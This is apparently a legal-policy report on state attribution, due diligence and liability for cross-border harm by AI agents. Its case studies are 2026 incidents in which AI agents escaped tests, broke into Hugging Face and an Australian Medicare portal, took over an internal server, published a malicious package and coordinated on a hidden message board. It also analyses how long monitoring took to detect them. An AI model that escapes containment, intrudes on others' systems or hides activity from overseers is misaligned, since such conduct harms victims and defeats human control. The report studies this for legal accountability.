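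Suppose a security agency pays for a laboratory's work on hacking models, helps to plan the programme and reviews progress every three months. During a test that the agency knows nothing about, an AI agent escapes and damages a foreign power company. If a court extended *Tadić* from armed groups to companies, the damage would probably count as the state's conduct, because the state had overall control of the laboratory. Under the ICJ's standard it would not, because the agency did not control that particular test. The ICJ's standard is the safer guide, since the tribunal in *Tadić* was trying an individual and did not have to decide whether a state was responsible.

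### Whether there must be a human act

These rules were written for people. According to the commentary, every act of a state consists of an act or omission by a person or group of people, and an AI agent is neither. The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin concluded in 2022 that attribution therefore requires human conduct that contributed to the breach, and that this conduct may not always be the operator's. She describes four situations.

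If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid and can also see the target, the soldier's conduct is enough to attribute the act to the state. An air defence system in automatic mode may fire at incoming threats before anyone can sensibly intervene, so the relevant conduct is that of whoever decided to deploy it and set its limits. Many systems fall between these two and recommend targets for an operator to approve. If the operator has the time and information to judge a recommendation, the approval is the relevant conduct. If not, Boutin bases the state's responsibility on the conduct of the officials who adopted the system.

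Boutin's last situation is a future system so independent that human choices are at most weakly connected to what it does. A court could treat it as acting under the state's instructions or control, but she is wary of this because it implies that machines are independent actors, and she would rather keep people in charge.

Boutin's approach also draws attention to decisions made long before an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using a new weapon would break international law. One that buys an AI weapon without checking breaches this obligation even if the weapon never harms anyone, so it has a reason to test before an accident.

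Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar result more directly. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so a commander's decision to use a weapon is the state's conduct, and attribution does not require proof that the decision caused the harm. In her example, an automated defence system at an army base detects armed people approaching at night. They are villagers fleeing a militia, and they carry machetes for protection. If the system fires at them without anyone confirming the target, the state has breached the laws of war through the commander who chose to rely on it.

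In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta likewise calls Boutin's reliance on causation a fundamental error. He cites Paola Gaeta's view that deployment by a state official is enough for attribution, even if the system is fully autonomous. The commentary supports them on this point because it bases attribution on legal criteria rather than a factual link. But causation can still matter when a court decides whether the state breached an obligation. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) explains that attribution identifies whose act it was, while causation, where the obligation requires it, limits the effects for which that act makes the state responsible.

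The disagreement will rarely change which state is responsible, because the operator, the commander and the procurement officer usually work for the same one. It could matter in a coalition if one state's officials chose the system and another state's operator had only seconds to approve its targets.

### AI systems as organs

Some scholars would attribute an AI system's acts directly to the state. Gupta reports Jaemin Lee's argument that the words "organ" and "entity" in the Articles could cover an AI system to which a state delegates authority. Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons, if armies ever field them, as legal agents of the state with the same status as its organs. She relies on an ICJ opinion that defined a legal agent of the United Nations very broadly, as any person through whom it acts, and she sees nothing in the court's reasoning that excludes objects.

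Pacholska proposes that future law attribute a weapon's conduct directly to the state, out of fairness to commanders. If the state is responsible only through the commander's breach, the commander may face a military court over a weapon that had passed its legal review and failed in conditions like those of its tests. Direct attribution would make the state responsible without blaming the commander or making the machine itself liable. International law has special rules on a state's responsibility for some objects, such as those it launches into space, but no general rule. Gupta objects that the proposal has no basis in the Articles, which refer to human beings throughout.

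Whether an AI agent is a tool or an organ of the state matters most when it exceeds its task. If it is only a tool, Article 7 applies to the official who used it, and the state could argue that this official followed instructions and breached nothing. If the agent is itself an organ, Article 7 covers almost everything it does. The main exception, for acts in a private capacity such as the Iran Air employee's demand for money, does not apply because software has no private capacity.

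### A malfunction nobody could foresee

Suppose an army installs thoroughly tested software to defend its own networks, and the software mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and wrecks the computers of a foreign port. On Pacholska's view, using the software was the state's conduct. Boutin would probably agree, because officials chose to deploy it and set its limits. But the more unexpected the malfunction was, the less their choices explain the outcome. If the software counts as an organ of the state, its attack on the port is itself the state's conduct. The state would therefore do better to argue that it breached no obligation than to deny that the conduct was its own.

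That argument works where the obligation requires fault. Pacholska thinks armed forces do not breach the rule against attacking civilians if they make an honest and reasonable mistake. In a variant of her example, human sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander approves the attack. If nobody could have checked further, she finds no breach, whether the mistake came from the software or the sentries. She bases her view on a few decisions and official statements, and other scholars disagree. Treating the machine as an organ of the state would complicate the defence, because a court might have to decide what counts as a reasonable mistake for a machine.

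Buchan argues that a state can breach the UN Charter's ban on the use of force without being at fault, although most writers think a breach requires intention. He cites China's response in 1999, when American aircraft using an outdated map bombed its embassy in Belgrade. China called the bombing a blatant violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", but this is weak evidence because China did not specifically mention the ban on force. Buchan's better evidence is that governments' recent statements on cyber operations do not make intention a condition of a breach. On his view, the port's country could have a claim even if the army had taken every care, provided that the damage was serious enough.

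The claim could still fail if nobody could have foreseen the damage. Australia and New Zealand consider the effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected, a test that Buchan classes as causation rather than fault. Marques also argues that states are responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of the AI systems they deploy. He counts known weaknesses, such as the possibility that an attacker will feed a model false data, as foreseeable. Experts may therefore argue over much the same questions under a rule without fault as they would in a negligence claim.

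A state in breach can also plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. Pacholska notes that the plea usually excuses a simple mechanical malfunction, but an overlooked design fault can make a state responsible for inadequate checks on a new weapon. Under Article 23, the plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk. A state that deploys a model knowing that nobody can fully predict the model's behaviour has arguably assumed the risk of malfunctions, including ones the state could not have described in advance. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay for material losses.

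### Private laboratories working for the state

If a defence ministry buys a model and soldiers run it, their use of the model is the state's conduct, even though a private company developed it. Attribution is harder to decide when a contractor runs the model itself. If the law authorises the company to carry out cyber attacks for the army, the company is exercising governmental authority, and its conduct counts as the state's even when it goes beyond its orders. But a company that is still developing the model is doing ordinary commercial work. If the model escapes from a company test before delivery, the escape is attributable to the state only if officials instructed, directed or controlled that test.

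In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. Even if they had agreed, coordination alone would not make their research the conduct of the United States. The agency's request to stop work also was not an instruction to carry it out.

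Suppose a state agency asks a laboratory to find weaknesses in an encryption system. The laboratory's AI agent does most of the analysis, then breaks into a foreign university's computers to get more processing power. If the agency designed the exercise, watched it and could stop it at any point, it probably had effective control of the operation. The break-in would be attributable to the state even if the agency had forbidden the AI agent to leave the laboratory's network.

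If the agency only asked for a result and left the method to the laboratory, attribution depends on whether the break-in was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Courts use a similar test to decide whether an employee's act was part of the job. The university's country could argue that the break-in was incidental because the AI agent was trying to finish its work, as OpenAI's models were when they entered Hugging Face's database. But according to the commentary, a state that gives private persons lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that those persons will carry out the instructions unlawfully. An AI agent that pursued an unrelated goal would clearly have gone beyond the task.

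The university's country would also have to identify an obligation that the break-in breached. Using someone else's processors is very unlikely to count as a use of force, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no damage violates another state's sovereignty.

A government is not responsible for what a laboratory's AI agents do merely because it funds or licenses the laboratory. The United States gave the contras far more support than that, and their conduct was still not attributed to it. Owning the laboratory is not enough either. A tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. A government that used its shares in a laboratory to make it attack a foreign network would be responsible for the attack. Even when a private company's conduct is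 not attributable to a state, the state may have breached its own duty to prevent harm by such companies.

Article 8 gives governments a reason not to supervise private laboratories closely. Officials who supervise a dangerous test can stop it, but their control makes the state more likely to be responsible if the test goes wrong. A government that provides money with little supervision runs less risk of attribution, much as Kolt warns that companies could benefit from giving up control of their AI agents. The judges in *Tadić* wanted to prevent states from avoiding responsibility this way, but the ICJ's test still allows it. A government can't do so when its own armed forces run the AI agent, because they remain an organ of the state however loosely they supervise the agent.

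## A state's duty to prevent harm by private AI developers

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally for a research task on medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into another agency's portal, which Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the next three months through emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tips, and staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

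The damage was slight. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He added that the system itself had not been compromised. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which reported that the model had run its own instructions on the server, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its handling of the response.

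The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nothing suggests the US government ordered the intrusion. Under the rules on attribution, the intrusion was therefore not the conduct of the United States. But a state can also break international law by failing to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by others, a duty known as due diligence. Australia could argue that the United States had not made such efforts with OpenAI.

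### From a smelter to the climate

The duty began with air pollution from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s and damaged crops and trees there. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It had already awarded $78,000, on top of $350,000 that Canada had agreed to pay for earlier damage. The tribunal also set rules for how the smelter had to operate from then on, so the ruling changed the company's behaviour.

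In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ concluded in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

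In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a private mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising the mill, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It considered the finding of breach a sufficient remedy, so Uruguay paid no compensation and the mill stayed open.

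*Corfu Channel* helps Australia very little because it applies when a government knows of a particular danger. Nothing indicates that American officials knew of the Medicare intrusion, which was over long before even OpenAI noticed it. *Pulp Mills* is more useful because it concerns controlling a risky activity in advance. Australia could rely on it to ask what rules the United States had imposed on developers before June.

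The International Law Commission set out this second duty in detail in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, which are separate from its articles on state responsibility from the same year. Under them, a state should require prior authorisation for a hazardous activity, based on an assessment of the risk to other countries. It should also notify the countries likely to be affected and warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles cover risks with a high probability of significant harm and risks with a low probability of disastrous harm. Many experts describe the risk from frontier AI as the second kind.

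### What counts as reasonable effort

The ICJ gave its fullest account of due diligence in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one carries particular weight because the judges were unanimous. The American Society of International Law counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years.

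Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for private companies' emissions. The court replied that a state's failure to regulate those companies is its own omission, so the state can be responsible for that failure even if the companies' conduct is not attributed to it. The same reasoning would apply to AI developers. It partly offsets the incentive that Article 8 gives governments not to supervise laboratories closely, because a government that does not supervise them at all may breach its duty of due diligence.

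How much a state must do depends partly on what it knows. The 2025 opinion requires states to act on plausible indications of danger without waiting for scientific certainty, and to actively seek the information they need. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by not asking developers about their tests, though a civilian superior sometimes can under the Rome Statute. The state must also do more when the harm is more probable or more serious. After the July intrusions, the American government could hardly deny knowing that AI agents sometimes break into strangers' computers. It has a stronger claim not to have known this in June, when fewer incidents were public.

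A state's duty also depends on its capacity, and the court expects more of rich states with developed institutions than of poor ones. Few states could do more about frontier AI than the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A small country that only hosts a rented data centre would have a weaker duty, but it might still have to act if it learned that an AI agent was attacking a hospital from that data centre.

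The measures must include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. The court expects states to use readily available technology against a risk, and it allows non-binding standards to help define what is reasonable. For AI, that could mean requiring developers to isolate test machines from the internet or to monitor them during tests. But due diligence is a duty of effort, so the United States would not be responsible for an escape through a flaw that nobody knew about if it had required sensible containment and inspected it properly.

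The Medicare case most directly tests the notification element. Up to 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's internal record, and at least another 29 between that record and its email. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the first delay, which only better monitoring could do. An official channel between the two governments might also have kept the message from sitting in a public inbox.

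### Whether the duty extends to computers

All of this assumes that a duty developed in cases about fumes, mines and rivers also covers software. The Commission's prevention articles apply only to activities that risk harm through their "physical consequences", and the 2025 opinion concerns the environment. A court could extend the existing cases without much difficulty to an AI agent that shut down the pumps at a water plant, but copied statistics are much further from anything a court has decided.

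The Medicare case probably also falls below the threshold of significant harm, given what Marles said about the data. Australia could answer that the duty arises from a *risk* of significant harm and, according to the ICJ, applies even where no harm has yet occurred. An AI agent that can run instructions on a statistics server might do the same on a hospital's server. This is a reasonable argument for better regulation in future, but a weak basis for claiming compensation.

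The duty in *Corfu Channel* is not limited to environmental harm, so it offers another basis for a duty to prevent harm by AI developers. A UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. In its 2021 report, the group said it expected states to take reasonable steps, within their capacity, to end such activity. But several governments, including those of Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France, consider due diligence in cyberspace legally binding. The United States said in the same UN process that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of this kind.

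Australia's own published position would not help it much either. Under that position, a state that is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and is able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so. The US government was apparently unaware of the intrusion, and an intrusion by a private company is not itself an internationally wrongful act, because the relevant rules bind states.

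The safest reading is that states already have a duty to control AI development that could cause serious physical damage abroad. Support is growing for a duty to prevent purely digital intrusions, but the United States, home to many of the leading developers, does not accept it.

### What states might have to require of developers

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious and irreversible. They combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must act to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, since nobody can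 show that the probability is zero.

The ICJ has since given them some support, but less than they claim. Its climate opinion used precaution to help determine how much care due diligence requires, not as a separate duty. It also called the standard for climate change stringent because reports by the UN's climate panel had established the danger beyond dispute. There is no comparable scientific consensus on AI. Human rights law is also limited because a state owes its duties mainly to people under its jurisdiction, and an Australian patient is not obviously under American jurisdiction. Still, their argument does not depend on how likely extinction is. Even on a modest reading, a government that has made no serious attempt to assess the risk would be hard to defend.

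*From Compute to Coercion* proposes a more practical approach, in which states carry out their duty by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access. The measures a state must require would depend on the likely harm, what the provider knows, and how much control it has over the customer's work. The companies themselves would have no obligations under international law. Identifying customers would help against an anonymous group renting machines for an attack, but it would not have helped in the Medicare case, because everyone knew who OpenAI was. Preserved records might have helped investigators in that case.

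California's frontier AI law already requires developers to report certain incidents, and it counts as an American effort because a regional government is an organ of its state. A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* explains that the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. The Medicare breach fell far below those thresholds. The law also has developers report incidents to a Californian agency, not to foreign governments.

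Congress may also need to close the gap in federal hacking law for break-ins that no human intended, as Sokhansanj notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). If it leaves the gap open for years, other countries will have a stronger argument that American regulation is inadequate.

California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the attack. In a dispute with Australia, the US government could cite the lawsuit as proof that American authorities enforce the law, while Australia could ask why nobody intervened sooner if OpenAI had lost control so often.

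### Paying without having broken the law

If AI had a treaty like the 1972 Space Liability Convention, Australia would not have to prove that American regulation was inadequate. When a space object damages people or property on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay, however careful it was. For collisions in space, the claimant has to prove fault. A launching state is any state that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site. It is also liable for damage from private launches. If an American company launches from New Zealand, both states can be liable, and the victim's state can claim the whole amount from either.

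An AI version of the space liability convention would make the United States pay for harm that OpenAI's models caused abroad, even if it regulated OpenAI perfectly. Claimants would no longer have to prove that the state failed to exercise due diligence, which is the hardest part of a due diligence claim. But negotiators would have to define new terms, since the space convention does not treat copied data as damage. Rockets also leave from a known place at a known time, whereas a company might train a model in one country, host it in a second and publish the weights for people in a hundred others to run. Governments accepted liability for space when they controlled nearly all launches and expected few accidents. They would be much warier of promising to pay for harm by every private AI agent.

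The Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss recommend that each state make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. Industry funds can add to this, and if the money is still not enough, the state should make sure that more is available. The principles are not binding, and they too cover only physical consequences. But they fit frontier AI better than the space convention does, because the company that can prevent an accident would be the first to pay for it.

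*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares several other schemes as models for AI harm that crosses borders. It sorts risks by their complexity and by how quickly someone must respond. AI does not fit any one category, because a chatbot's false medical advice, a sudden attack on a power grid and a slow loss of trust in public information need different remedies.

Tran considers the no-fault schemes for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines as a possible model for compensating individuals harmed by AI. International bodies paid claimants without requiring a lawsuit, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. A similar scheme could help someone injured by a foreign company's AI agent. But the public needed the vaccines urgently, whereas AI companies work mostly for profit. If governments paid for the harm, taxpayers would bear losses caused by companies that kept their profits.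 Tran finds public money easier to justify where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

The model for fast, large-scale shocks is the International Monetary Fund, which coordinates help for countries in a financial crisis. A similar arrangement might help a government restore services after an attack. But the Fund lends to states and does not compensate victims or penalise whoever caused the crisis, so copying it would do little to make developers careful. Tran also examines treaties on nuclear accidents, which direct all claims to the operator of the reactor. The equivalent of that operator in AI might be a start-up in a poor country that adapted someone else's AI model. Governments could also disagree about what counts as an AI incident, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any joint fund hard to negotiate.

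Tran does not propose a particular scheme. The concern about start-ups is valid where companies that adapt a model cause harm. But in the Medicare case the developer ran the AI agent itself, and a treaty limited to frontier developers would involve only a few large companies.

### What states have actually paid

Claims between states have seldom produced quick or full payment.

| Case | Claim or award | What the state paid | Time from the harm to the first payment |
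|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* | £843,947 awarded in 1949 | $2 million | 50 years |
| Cosmos 954 | About C$6 million claimed | C$3 million | 3 years |
| *DRC v. Uganda* | More than $11 billion claimed, $325 million awarded | Five yearly instalments of $65 million, from 2022 | 24 years |

Albania refused to pay the damages awarded against it in *Corfu Channel*. The two governments settled only in the 1990s, when Albania agreed to pay $2 million and Britain agreed to release gold that the Nazis had looted and Albania claimed. The payment was less than the award's dollar value in 1949, even before adjusting for inflation.

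Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell on northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed the part it attributed directly to the crash, and received half of its claim in 1981. The Soviet Union did not admit liability under the space convention, but Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. That probably helps to explain why the dispute took only three years.

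The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for invading it the year before. The ICJ found Uganda responsible in 2005, partly because it had not restrained rebel groups in Ituri, a district it occupied. The two states could not agree on compensation, so the court set the amount in 2022. For Ituri, it required Uganda to prove that its lack of vigilance had not caused a particular injury.

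A claim about AI regulation would more likely follow *Bosnian Genocide*. The ICJ held there that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, even though the massacre was not Serbia's act. But Serbia owed no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the killing. To receive compensation, Australia would likewise have to show that better American rules would have stopped the AI agent. If the agent exploited a weakness that no reasonable inspection would have found, the United States could have breached its duty and still owe no compensation.

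Several states may share responsibility. The 2025 opinion cites *DRC v. Uganda* for the principle that a court can divide responsibility for an injury among those who caused it, and confirms that an injured state can bring a claim against one responsible state without the others. If a developer in one country and a data centre in another both contributed to an attack, the victim's government could first bring a claim against whichever state was easier to take to court.

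### Getting a claim heard

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or for that dispute. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, so Australia would need American consent or a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the dispute. No such treaty exists for AI. The space convention lets either side demand a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

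Australian courts are not a substitute, because state immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging another country's government. Australian law makes an exception for injuries and damage to tangible property caused by an act or omission in Australia, but the Medicare breach caused neither, and any failure to regulate took place in the United States. In American courts, the US government has kept its immunity for most policy decisions, which probably include a decision not to regulate AI developers more strictly.

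A private victim also has to persuade its government to bring the claim, because only states can appear before the ICJ. If an AI agent from an American laboratory shut down a private hospital in Sydney, the hospital would usually have to try the American courts before Australia could bring its claim against the United States. The Australian government might refuse because it wants to protect an alliance or a trade negotiation, or it might settle for less than the hospital lost. The Medicare case avoids this problem because Services Australia is part of the government.

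Suing the company is easier, because OpenAI has no state immunity. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI would face legal consequences, and his government set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal. Cross-border claims against companies are still not simple. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI in 2023, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go ahead. An Australian court would have to decide whether it had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages, but generally not foreign criminal fines.

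### How a state's liability reaches a developer

When a state pays for harm by an AI agent, the developer has a financial reason to take more care only if the state passes the cost on:

developer's expected payment = state's expected payment × share passed on

In the running example, where $50 million of care cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%, the developer has to expect to pay at least $6.25 billion per accident. Suppose a due diligence claim has a 10% chance of success, while a treaty modelled on the space convention raises the chance of full payment to 90%. (Both figures are invented, and the developer has no other liability.)

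| Arrangement | State's expected payment per accident | Developer's expected payment | Care saves the developer each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence, half passed on | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 million |
| Space-style treaty, developer's share capped at $500 million | $9 billion | $0.45 billion | $3.6 million |
| Space-style treaty, 60% passed on | $9 billion | $5.4 billion | $43.2 million |
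| Space-style treaty, all passed on | $9 billion | $9 billion | $72 million |

The care is worth its cost only under the last arrangement. Even with a 90% chance of payment, the state has to pass on about 70% of what it pays.

Governments already use licences to make space companies bear some of the cost of accidents. Britain requires licensed satellite operators to indemnify the government against claims, usually up to a limit in the licence. An American launch company must insure against third-party claims up to the largest loss that the regulator considers probable, but for no more than $500 million. The government undertakes to seek funds from Congress for claims above the insured amount, up to a further ceiling. A similar cap for AI would protect a developer from ruin after a $10 billion accident, and the state could still compensate the victims in full. But the developer would have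 almost no reason to spend $50 million on precautions, as the second row of the table shows.

Without a licence condition or a statute, a state that has paid another state may have no claim against the developer. Even with a claim, it can recover only what the developer is able to pay. A company with $4 billion in assets and insurance would face an expected payment of at most $3.6 billion under the space-style treaty, however much the law allowed the state to recover.

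Regulation can have a larger effect than recourse, because the state can make the developer spend far more on care than the state itself would save in liability. If a state leaves the developer alone and has a 10% chance of having to pay for a $10 billion accident, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If it requires the $50 million programme and spends $3 million a year on inspections, it has probably met its duty of due diligence and owes nothing even if an accident happens. The state then saves $7 million a year, and the developer has to run the programme or lose its licence. Under the space-style treaty, the state would still pay for the remaining accidents, but the programme would save it $72 million a year, enough to justify paying for the programme itself if necessary.

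A government might not act on this calculation. It also considers the $50 million that regulation costs a company at home and the risk that the company will fall behind foreign competitors. The officials who decide against inspections do not pay the damages, and those in *Corfu Channel* took half a century to settle. For a country as rich as the United States, an expected cost of $10 million a year is too small to change policy by itself. A promise to other governments to license frontier tests and report escapes promptly might influence it more, because a breach would be visible within days and would not depend on a court's estimate of damages.

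## Detecting and proving what an AI agent did

A developer can report an escape only after noticing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models spent about three days breaking into Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed another week to connect them with the intrusion. Delays like this lower q, the chance of being held liable, which the accident model treats as a single number. In practice, somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to the developer, decide to sue or prosecute, and prove the case. If each step has an 80% chance of success, q is only about 41%. In the running example, that is too low to make the developer spend $50 million on care under strict liability or negligence, even if it could pay the full $10 billion.

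### How the July intrusions came to light

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Within hours, it had reconstructed what the attacker did. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had also told law enforcement but still did not know which model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's August technical report explains how the connection emerged. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research network that at first seemed unrelated. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the models had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. It might eventually have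 identified OpenAI without help, though a victim with a weaker security team probably would not have.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an AI agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they decide not to stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that AI agents have taken over an internal software server |
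| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the models were its own |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records and finds three cases |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the victims |

In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Both accounts can be true, because the activity OpenAI's team discovered was inside OpenAI's own network.

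Anthropic's cases, the earliest from April, stayed hidden for longer. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside computers before the package registry's security system removed it. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs all along, and Anthropic found all three cases within about a day of starting to look. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he considered analysing such logs to be basic monitoring and did not know why frontier developers were not doing it.

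### What Hugging Face would have to prove

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove breach of duty, causation and foreseeability. OpenAI's technical report makes all three easier to prove, partly because it adds detail about the warning signs that Axios described.

The strongest evidence of a breach is what OpenAI did after 5 July. It had just learned that AI agents had gained administrator control of the server that supplied their software. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. It then resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI can argue that it repaired what it knew about, but two days is a short time to conclude that nothing else was wrong. The company accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could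 have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also writes that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' message board at the time. That is a weak defence, because the staff who investigated on 27 June had found the board, and courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge.

In May, agents in unrelated training runs had already used strangers' exposed credentials to search Hugging Face's site and create a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July intrusion. If OpenAI knew about the May activity by July, or should have known from its logs, that activity would still help to show that such harm was foreseeable.

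To prove causation, Hugging Face must show that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later ran the automated reviewer from its public products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If the reviewer had run during the test and only alerted staff, it would not have distorted the measurement of the models' abilities until someone stopped the test.

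American evidence law prevents a claimant from using a company's later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Many courts do not extend this protection to a report on what went wrong. If OpenAI had published nothing, Hugging Face would have had to seek the evidence through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. A claimant reaches that stage only if a judge first finds the claim plausible. Companies can keep some findings confidential by having their lawyers commission the investigation. OpenAI used outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, partly to assist its lawyers.

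### Inferring carelessness from the accident

A victim with no such documents can sometimes rely on the accident itself as evidence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, who could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court held that the accident was evidence of carelessness, since barrels do not normally fall out of windows, and that the owner had to explain it. This rule is called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It applies only if the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and in most American states it allows but does not require a jury to infer carelessness.

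OpenAI clearly controlled its test. It is less clear that a model's escape normally means somebody was careless, because people have almost no experience of frontier models in closed tests. Anthropic's victims have a better argument, because a test machine that everyone believes to be offline does not usually have a live internet connection unless somebody failed to check.

Anthropic and its contractor Irregular might each blame the other for that. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him to explain their conduct. A court could treat the two companies the same way, although judges have seldom extended *Ybarra* beyond medicine.

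### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Under Article 9 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, if a claimant shows that a claim is plausible and requests relevant evidence, the court must order the company to disclose it. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it consists of millions of log entries.

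Article 10 then requires courts to presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

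The last presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others. German courts normally require a judge to be fully convinced, so "likely" is a much lower standard. In Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that something is more likely than not, the presumption changes little. Article 9 covers only evidence the company has, so a developer that never kept logs has none to disclose. The directive would not help Hugging Face, both because Hugging Face is a company and because OpenAI's research model was never on the market.

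### Inference between states

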